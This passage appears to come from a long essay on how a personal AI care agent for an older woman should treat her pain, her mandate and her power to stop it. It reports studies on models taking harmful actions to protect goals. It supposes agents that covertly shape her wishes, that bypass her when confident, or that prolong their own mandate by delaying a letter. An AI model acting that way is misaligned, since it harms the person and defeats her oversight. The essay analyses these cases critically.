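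Adding 20 minutes of pain raises the total on any scale. But whether a short, sharp pain is worse than a long, mild one depends on how much worse a 6 is than a 3, and only Ruth can judge that. A third route with 90 minutes at 3 has 270 pain-minutes, which is worse than the 240 from 40 minutes at 6. If a 6 is four times as bad as a 3, though, the 40 minutes at 6 are equivalent to 160 minutes at 3, and the long route is much better.

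Memory matters for its own sake as well. Ruth's hour on the hill is soon over, but she may think about it all evening, and how she remembers it will affect whether she goes tomorrow. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain that only improved their memory of a procedure, but that patients who had tried both the shorter and longer versions would generally choose the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should guide doctors.

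Ruth's agent can at least avoid deciding this behind her back. The colonoscopy patients had consented to the trial, but nobody told them which version they were having, and the staff behaved the same way throughout so that the patients wouldn't guess. That was reasonable in an experiment lasting half an hour. If the agent did something similar every day, it would be shaping what Ruth wants without her knowledge. It could make her want the walks more or less. For example, without lying to her or taking anything away, it could have the taxi collect her at the top of the steepest stretch, so that every walk ended at its most painful point, and wait for her to lose interest in the hill.

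The agent should instead tell Ruth, "The lane adds 20 minutes at a pain level of about 3. You may remember the day as easier if you end that way." The colonoscopy trial doesn't show whether a gentle ending still works on someone who knows its purpose, but Ruth loses very little if it doesn't.

### Dread

Dreading pain can also be unpleasant. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, had 35 people choose between more electric shocks sooner and fewer later, or between fewer sooner and more later, with delays of up to about 15 minutes. They then delivered the chosen shocks. They excluded from the results two people who said the shocks didn't bother them. The other 33 took the larger number of shocks on about a third of choices, mostly to get them over with. Eight of them always chose the earlier shocks, however many there were.

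In a second experiment, 30 people chose between imaginary dental appointments up to 237 days ahead. Fifteen would accept worse pain to have it sooner, 12 showed no clear preference about timing, and 3 preferred to wait.

The researchers compared several mathematical accounts of these choices. In the one that fitted best, dread grows as the pain approaches, and a person who is choosing adds up all the dread they expect to feel on the way. A simplified version that counts in days is

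$$D(T) = \gamma^{T}x + \alpha\,(\gamma + \gamma^{2} + \dots + \gamma^{T})\,x$$

where *x* is how bad the pain will be, *T* is the number of days until it comes, γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that shrinks the pain for each day of distance, and α (alpha) is the weight the person gives to dread. The first term is the pain itself as it looks from today, and the second is the dread.

Suppose Ruth's doctor can inject her knee this afternoon, at a pain of 5, or in three weeks with better numbing, at a pain of 3. If γ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the injection this afternoon counts as 5 and the later one as about 6, nearly all of it dread, so by her own valuation she is better off having it today. Three weeks of dread are unpleasant too, and an agent that counted only the pain of the injection would undercount what she goes through. It would book the later date and treat her preference for today as a mistake.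 But the agent can't assume that she feels dread, since some people in both experiments preferred to delay pain.

An agent can cause dread. If it sent Ruth a forecast of the next day's knee pain every evening, she would think about the pain for longer, and she could rarely use the information. Wording matters too. When Story and colleagues described the same shocks as a reduction from a higher number, people chose the earlier shocks 67% of the time, compared with 74% when the shocks were described as an increase. The difference is modest, but an agent that talks to Ruth every day would have many chances to produce it.

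### The price of someone else's pain

People weigh another person's pain differently from their own. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which "deciders" chose between options that combined different sums of money with different numbers of painful shocks. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went either to the decider or to an anonymous stranger. The choices were secret. According to PsyPost, 160 people took part.

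According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, participants gave up an average of 20p for each shock they spared themselves and 40p for each one they spared a stranger. They wanted an average of about 30p to add a shock for themselves and 50p to add one for the stranger.

An agent that learned from choices like these how much weight to give pain would be a poor judge of Ruth's choices. A person offered 40p to take a shock would usually accept, but someone deciding for her who priced her pain at 50p would refuse. Similarly, the hill could be worth the pain to Ruth but not to an agent that gave her knee pain the weight people give strangers' pain. Her daughter might give it even more weight, since *Social discounting of pain* reports that people will take worse pain themselves to spare those close to them than they would to spare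 strangers.

The experiment doesn't match Ruth's case exactly, though, because the decider profited from the stranger's pain. Deciders may have been reluctant to make money that way rather than especially concerned for the stranger. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015) supports that reading. When people divided shocks between themselves and someone else with no profit at stake, 15 of 47 kept more than half for themselves, a smaller share than had favoured the stranger in the money experiment. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), the extra concern for others disappeared when deciders stood to lose money instead of gaining it. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) replicated the original result in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, but they also found that people were unwilling to take pain themselves for someone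 else's benefit.

When Ruth walks up the hill, she gets both the pain and the benefit, so nobody else gains at her expense. Outsiders might therefore weigh her pain much as she does, though they might still be more cautious. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* (2022), people chose a certain option over a gamble more often when deciding about a stranger's pain than when deciding about their own or their partner's.

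The prices also show that one person can put two values on the same pain. Deciders would pay 20p to be rid of a shock but wanted 30p to take on another. If the agent asked Ruth what she would give to have no pain in her knee, and used her answer to decide whether she would accept a new pain from an exercise, it would underestimate what she would want in return. It has to ask her about the choice she is facing.

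### A pump with a button

In patient-controlled analgesia, the patient decides how much pain to put up with and hospital staff decide how much drug is safe. A patient recovering from surgery presses a button, and a pump sends a small dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein. The staff set the size of each dose and the minimum time between doses. If each dose were 1 mg and the minimum time were six minutes, the patient could get no more than 10 mg in an hour. The limit is there because opioids can dangerously slow breathing, which *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* (Motamed, 2022) lists as a complication.

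Cochrane's *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia* (2015) combined 49 randomised trials. In these trials, 1,725 patients could give themselves opioids by pressing a button, and 1,687 received opioids in other ways, such as by asking a nurse. Over the first day, patients with the button rated their pain 9 points lower on a 100-point scale. They used about 7 mg more morphine, or its equivalent, and more of them itched (15% against 8%). Other side effects and the length of hospital stay were about the same. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate to low in quality.

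Satisfaction differed more than pain did. Among patients who had the button, 81% were satisfied, compared with 61% of those who didn't. Some of that difference may come from the extra morphine, from not having to wait for a nurse, or from people liking to control their own relief. It is less certain that the button relieves pain better. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites another combined analysis that found no better pain relief with the button than with opioids injected by a nurse. In *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues pooled nine trials and found little or no difference in pain relief between the button and opioid tablets after knee and hip replacements.

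The pump sets a maximum dose but no minimum. In the trials that Cochrane reviewed, it gave no steady background dose, so a patient who preferred a clear head to relief could leave the button alone. Ruth's dispenser could work the same way. It could withhold a fourth tablet in a day when three is the safe maximum, and do nothing on a day when she took none.

Patient-controlled pain relief needs a patient who is able to press the button. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (2026) describes the best candidates in intensive care as patients who are awake, cooperative and stable. A patient who grows too drowsy also stops pressing, which helps protect them from an overdose. A kind relative who pressed the button for them would remove that protection. Ruth's agent would be like that relative if it nagged her into taking a pill that makes her drowsy.

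### How happy is too happy

A limit on relief is easy to defend when too much of the drug can kill, but harder to defend when the patient wants more of something pleasant and the danger is less clear. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain deliver a current that doctors can adjust. It centres on a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and pleasure.

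Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist, tested settings after a battery change. At 1 volt the man rated his well-being at about 2 out of 10 and his anxiety at 8. At 4 volts his well-being was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts he felt ecstatic, almost out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which brought both to a roughly normal level. The next day he asked for a higher setting so he could be "a little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, and the man went home on 3 volts. He eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

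Synofzik and colleagues object to raising someone's happiness this way because nobody has shown that it does people good, it could seriously harm them, and it is expensive. They find no convincing objection in principle. They compare the electrodes to a heart pacemaker, which patients don't calibrate for themselves. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replies that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

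Frank's reply is persuasive unless the setting alters the patient's judgment. A manic man might think his state was excellent, but his opinion would be weak evidence that he should stay in it. Nautilus also describes a woman in a 1986 case report who had an electrode for chronic pain and a control she could turn up herself. The stimulation turned out to be erotic. Over two years she came to spend whole days using the control, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Unlike the morphine pump, her device seems to have had no limit strict enough to prevent this.

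Ruth, by contrast, wants less relief than her doctor would give her. Pressing a treatment on someone also needs a much stronger reason than declining to supply it. Synofzik declined to turn up a current that he would have been responsible for, while an agent that pushed the painkiller would be putting a drug into a person who had refused it.

Synofzik and colleagues recommend judging a mood by how the person functions in each part of life, because the same feeling can help in one and do damage in another. Ruth's agent could still use this test by asking whether she is sleeping, cooking and seeing friends. Pain rated 6 that ends when she takes her boots off matters less than pain rated 3 that wakes her every night.

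### How the five views count her pain

The five views can be compared by what each implies about the longer walk if Ruth picked it only because she remembers it as easier.

| View | How her accepted pain counts | What the agent does about the longer walk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her choices | At whatever value she puts on it | Tells her it hurts more in total, then leaves it to her |
| Act on her preferences | As a cost, which her choices help to measure | Asks what the extra 20 minutes give her |
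| Promote her good | In full, against what the pain brings her | Recommends the shorter walk if she gains nothing from the lane |
| Protect her power to choose | Only where pain, or the pill, stops her doing things | Keeps both walks open |
| Weigh duties by a rule | As lost benefit or, in the Andersons' later version, as harm | Accepts a fully autonomous choice |

The view based on preferences has the most trouble here because it relies on repeated choices as evidence. The cold-water students would have kept choosing the longer trial, even though they would have preferred less pain when asked directly. Watching Ruth for a year would only strengthen the agent's belief that she likes the longer walk. This is one case of the difficulty in telling a preference from a mistake, but here the agent has a partial remedy, because it knows which way memory tends to err and can ask Ruth during the walk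 as well as after it.

With 60 pain-minutes at stake, none of the views would justify more than a remark. They would differ if the pain rose to 9 and kept Ruth awake most nights, and she still refused every painkiller because she had always managed without. An agent that follows her choices would make sure she knew about drugs that wouldn't make her drowsy, and then drop the subject. An agent that protects her options would press the point that exhaustion was also keeping her off the hill. A hard paternalist might ring her doctor over her objection, and a hedonist would have the strongest reason to, since on that theory the pain makes her life worse whatever she thinks about it. On an objective-list theory that includes self-command, her endurance might itself be good for her, though a month without sleep would be a serious harm to accept for it.

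### When pain means injury

Pain can also be a sign that something is damaging Ruth's body, and agreeing to the pain doesn't mean agreeing to the damage. She may accept pain at a 6 every day because she thinks her knee isn't being harmed. If it is, she made that decision without knowing a fact that matters to it.

The agent can't tell from the score alone which case it is. Nociceptive pain, as IASP defines it, comes from actual or threatened damage to tissue outside the nervous system. But nerves can also become sensitised and respond more strongly to the same input, and many people report pain where there is no tissue damage. IASP says that others should accept such reports as pain. A steady 6 might therefore mean that a joint is getting worse, or that it is sensitised but no worse than last year.

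Ruth has accepted pain that starts on the steep part and fades by evening. If her knee swells, gives way, hurts in a new place or still aches the next morning, the agent has something new to tell her and a good reason to suggest that she see a doctor. It should say what it has noticed and why that could matter, but it should not call the problem an injury just to win an argument about the hill.

If her knee gives way, the fall figures are also out of date. If the weak knee raised the hill's addition to her yearly risk of a serious fall from 5 percentage points to 15, the walks would stop being worth it once such a fall was worse than losing about 6.7 years of walks, instead of 20. The agent should give her the new figure, and she may well decide differently.

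If the doctor finds that the pain is not a sign of new damage, the agent should stop treating it as a warning. If the doctor finds that each climb is wearing out the joint, Ruth has a choice between climbing every day for a few years and climbing less often for longer. Her willingness to bear pain doesn't settle that choice, so the agent should ask her about it separately. She would also have a reason not to take a painkiller just before a climb, because it could hide pain that should make her turn back.

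Her acceptance also lapses when she can no longer express it. IASP notes that someone who can't speak may still be in pain and need treatment. If Ruth were confused in hospital after a fall, her years of walking with pain at 6 would be no reason to leave her pain at 6, because she accepted it so that she could walk the hill. The agent should tell the staff that she dislikes being drowsy, and that the pain she put up with on her walks doesn't show how much she would accept in a hospital bed.

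## Who set the purpose, and who can withdraw it

Ruth accepted pain so that she could walk the hill, but that doesn't mean she accepted it in a hospital bed. Her mandate is limited in the same way. She signed it for the reasons she had then, and the agent still acts on it every day, though she may have changed her mind since. A court, her daughter or a company might instead have set the purpose without her. The agent's right to go against her present choice depends on who set the purpose and, if Ruth did, whether she has changed her mind.

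### Where a mandate gets its authority

If Ruth wants the agent's help today, its mandate is a standing request that she can change or cancel whenever she likes. The agent has no more authority over her than her gardener does.

If Ruth signed last year and objects today, the agent needs a reason to follow her earlier decision over her current one. Her signature alone isn't enough, because people usually sign up for help without meaning to give up the right to refuse it. The UK's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* follows the same principle. It lets adults give someone a power of attorney over their welfare, but the attorney may decide only when the adult lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes they do. The adult can revoke the power at any time while they have the capacity to do so. So if Ruth had appointed her daughter, her daughter would still have no say over the hill today. The Act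 also requires a welfare attorney to be an individual aged 18 or over, so Ruth couldn't give the power to her agent.

A court can also give someone else authority by appointing a guardian to decide for an adult who can't. Supplying the agent does not by itself give a relative or company that power. If Ruth's daughter bought the agent and wrote its purpose, she could cancel the subscription, but she would have no more authority over her mother's walks than before. The same goes for an insurer that paid for the agent in the hope of fewer hospital bills.

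Two people with the same job and equally good intentions can have different authority. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power*, a guardian cannot revoke a power of attorney that the adult granted earlier. If the guardian and the attorney disagree about health care, the attorney's decision takes precedence unless a court orders otherwise, because the adult chose the attorney.

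### Two standards for deciding on someone's behalf

Suppose Ruth has a stroke at 80 and can no longer weigh up where to live. She could stay in her house, which has steep stairs, or move to a flat near her daughter. A guardian using substituted judgement would ask which home Ruth would choose if she could, while one using the best-interests standard would ask which is better for her.

The Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* requires guardians to make the decision they reasonably believe the adult would make, based on the adult's past and current directions, opinions, values and actions. If they can't work out what the adult would choose, or if that choice would "unreasonably harm or endanger" the adult, they must act in the adult's best interests. They then consider professional advice and what a reasonable person in the adult's position would consider, including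 the consequences for others.

Everything Ruth has said suggests that she would choose the house, so her guardian would have to decide whether the stairs are an unreasonable danger. A cautious guardian could justify choosing the flat just by treating small risks as unreasonable. But the exception for unreasonable danger is hard to do without, since few people would want a guardian to act on a guess about their wishes if it would lead to disaster.

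England and Wales use best interests throughout. According to the official notes to the Act, the UK Parliament left the term undefined because the decisions it covers vary so much. The Act does list what a decision-maker must consider, including the person's past and present wishes, anything they wrote while they had capacity, the beliefs and values that would have influenced them, and whether a less restrictive option would work as well. Decision-makers must also consult anyone the person named, where practicable. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give the person's wishes, so two careful people could follow it and put Ruth in different places.

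Substituted judgement depends on guessing correctly what the person would choose, and relatives guess patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. The best-interests standard doesn't require that guess, but the decision-maker's own idea of a good life can influence the decision. Washington law tries to limit this by forbidding guardians to substitute their own values or opinions for the adult's. An AI agent's equivalent of a guardian's opinions would be the settings its designer chose, such as how often it assumes that people err, and a judge or relative would find those harder to notice.

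An agent could help under either standard without deciding anything. It would have years of dated remarks in which Ruth explained what the house meant to her, and it could give them to whoever had to choose. Neither standard applies to her at 72, when she can decide for herself. If the agent acted on its own judgment of what was best for her, it would be treating her as if a court had placed her under guardianship.

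### Supporting a decision instead of making it

Many disability campaigners want to abolish both standards. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees equal recognition before the law, and the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) gives its interpretation in *General comment No. 1*. The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skill, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. People differ in decision-making skill, but in the committee's view everyone has legal capacity, and poor skill does not justify taking it away.

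This rules out tests like the one in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which assesses whether a person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee rejects such tests because people apply them in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities, and because the tests are based on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind.

The committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. The person still makes the decision and chooses people to help, for instance by explaining the options in plain language or interpreting unusual ways of communicating. If nobody can establish what the person wants after serious efforts, the helpers should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". This is close to substituted judgement, but without Washington's exception for harm.

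The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made its position on substitute decision-making stricter with a correction in 2018. The original text defined the practice by three features: someone removes a person's legal capacity, someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, and decisions rest on the person's supposed best interests. The correction replaced "and" with "or", so any one feature is now enough. On that definition, an English attorney arguably counts as a substitute decision-maker even though the person chose them, because the attorney has to act in the person's best interests. Governments have been slow to change. According to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025), the committee expressed concern in 2025 about the large number of people with disabilities still under guardianship in Finland.

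Ruth's agent would make a better supporter than guardian. It can explain the fall figures as often as she likes and help her put a question to her doctor. The committee's conditions would suit it too. Ruth could refuse or end the support at any time. Safeguards would protect her from undue influence, which the committee recognises by signs of fear, threat, deception or manipulation, but they would also have to respect her right "to take risks and make mistakes".

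The committee's position is hardest to accept when a person is in crisis. The committee says that others must respect the person's decisions even then, and it calls for an end to forced psychiatric treatment. But some of the people it means to protect want others to be able to override their decisions in a crisis and treat them against their will.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

In a self-binding directive, a person who is well asks others to overrule them during a later illness. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of German patients and professionals, these directives differ from other advance plans because they can authorise involuntary admission and treatment, and because the person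 can't revoke them in the circumstances for which they were written.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers to an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. The survey asked whether a person's advance care plan should stand even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought this was a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

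The researchers then studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking, so they want others to act on what they decided when well. One supporter, who gives staff permission to detain them if needed, wrote that "it gives back the power to me". Among the 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking while ill could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to insist on hospital anyway. Another thought that even when mad they would have "the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones". About half the opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date.

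Lawyers and ethicists have worried most that doctors might enforce a directive too early, while the person can still decide, but only 12 of the 565 respondents raised this. Most seemed to regard becoming severely ill as a distinct change they would recognise from earlier episodes. Experience of compulsory treatment hadn't put the supporters off, since 36% of them had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

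The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it or the version for carers, most respondents were white British and well educated, and the question began with the words that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. Even so, several hundred people with direct experience wanted the option, and Gergel and colleagues argue that this challenges the UN committee's view that involuntary treatment always violates human rights. The committee also says that people should decide for themselves when an advance directive takes effect and when it ends, and that they may end support at any time. These two rights conflict in a self-binding directive, because the person uses the first to give up the second.

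The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, Dutch law requires an independent doctor to confirm that the person has capacity when writing the directive. The directive must state the circumstances that trigger it, the treatment and its maximum length, and the conditions for stopping. Legal authorisation can then take more than four weeks, by which time a manic episode may already have caused harm. An interview study of Dutch patients and professionals, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few people complete a directive and that doctors rarely use one to provide compulsory care.

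Theorists disagree about whether a directive should bind someone who still has capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that the contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a more cautious model, in which others may enforce a directive only after an assessment finds that the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. The directive helps with that assessment by describing what losing capacity looks like in that person.

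Under the cautious model, Ruth could write, "If I'm out at night and can't say where I live, ring my daughter, even if I tell you not to." That instruction names a situation, an action and a sign that she can no longer decide. If she instead wrote in June, "Never let me climb in ice, whatever I say," she might still be clear-headed on an icy morning in January and have new spikes on her boots. The survey's respondents could point to an illness that separated their two selves, but Ruth in January differs from Ruth in June only in that she can see the path. The agent should read her words back to her and then let her decide.

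### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent could work out for itself when to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot has thought of something to do. It can go ahead without giving the person a chance to stop it, tell the person its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

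Say Ruth's agent is thinking of ringing her daughter about the walks. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the call would help Ruth, by 10 units, because her daughter would start coming along. There is a 0.4 probability that it would harm her by 10, because her daughter would try to stop her. If the agent rings without asking, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

Dropping the idea is worth 0. If the agent asks Ruth and she never errs, she will allow the call when it would help and forbid it when it would harm, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her answer is useful because she knows how her daughter would react. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could either help or harm.

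Now suppose that Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She then allows a helpful call with probability 1 − *e* and a harmful one with probability *e*, so asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

At *e* = 0.1 asking is worth 5, which is still much better than ringing without asking her. At 0.4 the two are equal, and above 0.4 the agent expects to do better by not asking.

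The threshold of 0.4 is also the agent's own chance of being wrong about the call. This holds generally when the possible gain and loss are equal. If the agent thinks its plan is good with probability *p*, and *p* is more than a half, then asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10, so asking is better only when

$$e < 1 - p.$$

In other words, the agent should consult Ruth only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that was 95% sure of itself would not consult someone who was right 94% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain what the person wants does best by waiting only if the person never errs.

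They think this is sometimes the correct result. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the child can't judge its driving. But the same reasoning would apply to any adult whose judgement an agent had come to doubt, and the agent itself estimates both how often its plans are good and how often the person misjudges them. Suppose its plans are good 60% of the time and Ruth always judges them correctly, so she turns down 40%. If the agent's designer counted every refusal as a mistake, the agent would wrongly put her error rate at 0.4, the point at which asking her stops being worthwhile.

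A fixed error rate also exaggerates how often people get important things wrong. In the noisily rational model, mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, and someone who erred 40% of the time when the stakes were 10 units would be choosing almost at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove their central results for a person who never errs, then use the noisily rational model to allow for mistakes. They find that the robot has most reason to wait when it is unsure what the person wants and the person seldom errs. But a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. They also warn that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. Ruth's agent has access to her watch and her messages, so it could in principle learn more from those and then decide without her.

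In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn from a person's choices, which is more realistic. In their example, it learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which of two recipes they prefer, and its estimate is much tighter after 30 comparisons than after 8. They confirm that a robot must be uncertain about what the person wants if it is to keep its off switch working. That is worrying for an agent that stays with one person for years, because the better it came to know Ruth, the less reason it would have to let her stop it.

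### When the person and the agent know different things

In the original game, Ruth knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an agent can do better by sometimes not asking, even if the person reasons perfectly. In their example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

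| Her computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she says yes when she has the new system and no when she has the old one, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, with a value of 7/4, if the assistant asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system without asking, since the worst result of running it is −1.

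Giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a little, can sometimes make the agent ask less. But Garber and colleagues also show that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her and lose nothing. In the file example, she would run the code only when it matched her system, which is worth 2. Ruth's agent can usually do this, since it can tell her in a sentence what her watch recorded.

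A question can mislead, however, if the person doesn't know why the agent is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the bracket is broken and the stack will fall, but its supervisor can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, with a loss of 840, and a 70% chance of a clean lift, with a gain of 430. That averages to a gain of 49, so she would approve the lift if the robot asked. Asking also lowers the payoff, so the robot lifts without asking and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would take the question as a warning and stop the lift.

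Ruth could make the supervisor's mistake. If the agent asked every evening whether to book a check-up, she would soon say no without thinking, even on the evening after her watch had recorded an irregular heartbeat. The agent should ask only when it needs to, and begin by saying why it is asking.

### A switch that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion

In safety tests, language models have sometimes taken harmful actions to protect goals they were assigned, a pattern that Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examine in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. A person should therefore be able to stop an agent whether or not the agent thinks stopping is wise.

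*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what designers want from an agent that people can shut down. It should let them do so, neither prevent nor cause the shutdown, and otherwise get on with its work. The condition against causing shutdown matters for Ruth because an agent that found her difficult could provoke her into switching it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent that keeps the switch within the person's reach even when it is sure what they want. It proves that over a single step such an agent will wait for the person even where an agent that maximised expected reward would not. The design also requires truthfulness, which removes the agent's reason to lie to someone to get them to press the switch.

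The same paper proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm, and that an agent that does good on average may resist correction. A working off switch would therefore protect Ruth from an agent she no longer wanted, but it wouldn't improve the agent's advice about her knee.

### Scope, expiry and review

Ruth's mandate gives its purpose in one sentence, which an agent could read as permission for anything that serves that purpose, including going through her post for signs of illness. Powers of attorney are a better model. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a welfare attorney can't refuse life-sustaining treatment for someone unless the document expressly authorises it. Ruth's mandate should likewise list each serious power separately, such as contacting her doctor or spending her money, and the agent should assume it has no power that isn't listed.

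Even the powers it names need limits. An attorney may restrict the movements of someone who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and the restriction must be in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is. So if Ruth's memory failed and her daughter held the power, her daughter couldn't justify keeping her indoors all year just because the hill raises her risk of a fall from 5% to 10%. A neighbour walking with her might prevent most of the harm.

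The authority behind a mandate also determines how it ends:

| Who set the purpose | When the agent may override Ruth | Who can end the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who still wants the help | Never | Ruth, at once |
| Ruth, in a self-binding instruction | In the situation she described, once someone independent finds that she can't decide | Ruth, while she can decide |
| An attorney she appointed | When she can't make the decision, within the attorney's powers | Ruth, while she can decide |
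| A court | Within the powers the court granted | The court, which Ruth can ask to end it |
| A relative or company with no legal power over her | Never | Ruth, at once |

Dutch directives must say how long compulsory treatment may last, and Ruth's mandate should have an end date too. A year is short enough for her to remember why she signed. If she forgot to renew it, the agent should by default lose its power to contact other people but keep answering her questions and filling the dispenser. She could, however, choose to let it keep calling an ambulance when she has fallen and doesn't answer, until she cancels that permission.

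The mandate also needs a review when the agent changes. If its maker released an update that made it twice as cautious about falls, the agent would treat Ruth differently under the same mandate she had signed. She should get a plain account of the change and a chance to refuse it. A friend or a nurse she chose could do the review, but not the agent or the company that sells it, since both might have reasons to find no problems.

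Reviews matter most when a court has set the purpose, because Ruth couldn't end the mandate herself. In Washington, guardians must tell the court immediately if the adult becomes able to exercise rights the court had removed. The Washington State Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult* lets the adult ask for the guardianship to end and choose a lawyer, whose reasonable fees the court awards. Once there is initial evidence for ending the guardianship, the court must end it unless someone proves that the grounds for a guardian still exist. Even a message from the adult can lead to a hearing if it gives good reason to think the guardianship should change.

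An agent working for Ruth's guardian might handle that letter, and might also be the first to notice that she could follow a conversation again. If it delayed the letter or kept quiet about her recovery, it could prolong its own mandate without disobeying anyone. It should send the letter the same day and report the improvement as promptly as it would a decline.

### If Ruth says stop

One evening, after an argument about the hill, Ruth tells the agent to stop. She might mean that it should drop the subject, or that she wants it out of her house. The agent should immediately go quiet and stop monitoring her, then ask which she meant. It doesn't need to ask first, because stopping is easy to reverse.

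If she wants to stop the agent, it should tell her once what she will lose. The main loss is that nobody will know if she falls and can't reach the phone. It should leave her a list of her pills and appointments. It should not exaggerate the danger, ask her to confirm several times, or ring her daughter before it obeys. She might regret it in the morning, but she could switch the agent back on, and the risk overnight is small. Her 10% yearly chance of a serious fall, if spread evenly, is about 1 in 3,650 on any one day. The danger over a year without the agent is considerable, so she could agree when she signs that it may send her one message, a month after she stops it, asking whether she wants it back.

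The five views differ on why the agent should obey. If it follows Ruth's choices, her saying "stop" is enough. If it acts on her preferences, "stop" is only strong evidence of what she wants, and the off-switch game shows how a confident agent could discount it. The Andersons' rule would let the agent try once more to persuade her only if it doubted that her decision was fully autonomous. An agent that maximised her welfare or her options might calculate that she was better off with it and stay. Even a hard paternalist should want the switch to work, because an agent that had misjudged what was good for her would be as sure that it ought to stay as one that had judged correctly.

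Suppose Ruth is 80, has dementia and pulls the watch off every morning. Under English law she could revoke her daughter's power of attorney only if she had the capacity to do so, but her daughter would have to take her present feelings into account. The UN committee would say that she has refused the support. On either view, the agent shouldn't make up a story about what the watch is for to get her to wear it again. It should stop the monitoring she is resisting and tell her daughter, who would otherwise be deciding without knowing what Ruth now wants. Her daughter could then look for something Ruth minded less, such as a sensor on the front door.

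## How monitoring and advice change the person

Ruth's daughter would need to know what Ruth now wants, and so would an agent acting on any of the five views. Each view treats her wishes as independent of the agent, but after a year of daily messages, the agent may have helped to form them. If it then acts on those wishes, its decision partly reflects its own influence on her.

Other people influence everyone's wishes, and Ruth's daughter and doctor also influence hers. But the agent talks to her every day, always with the same purpose, and its sensors record how she responds.

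### Preferences that move

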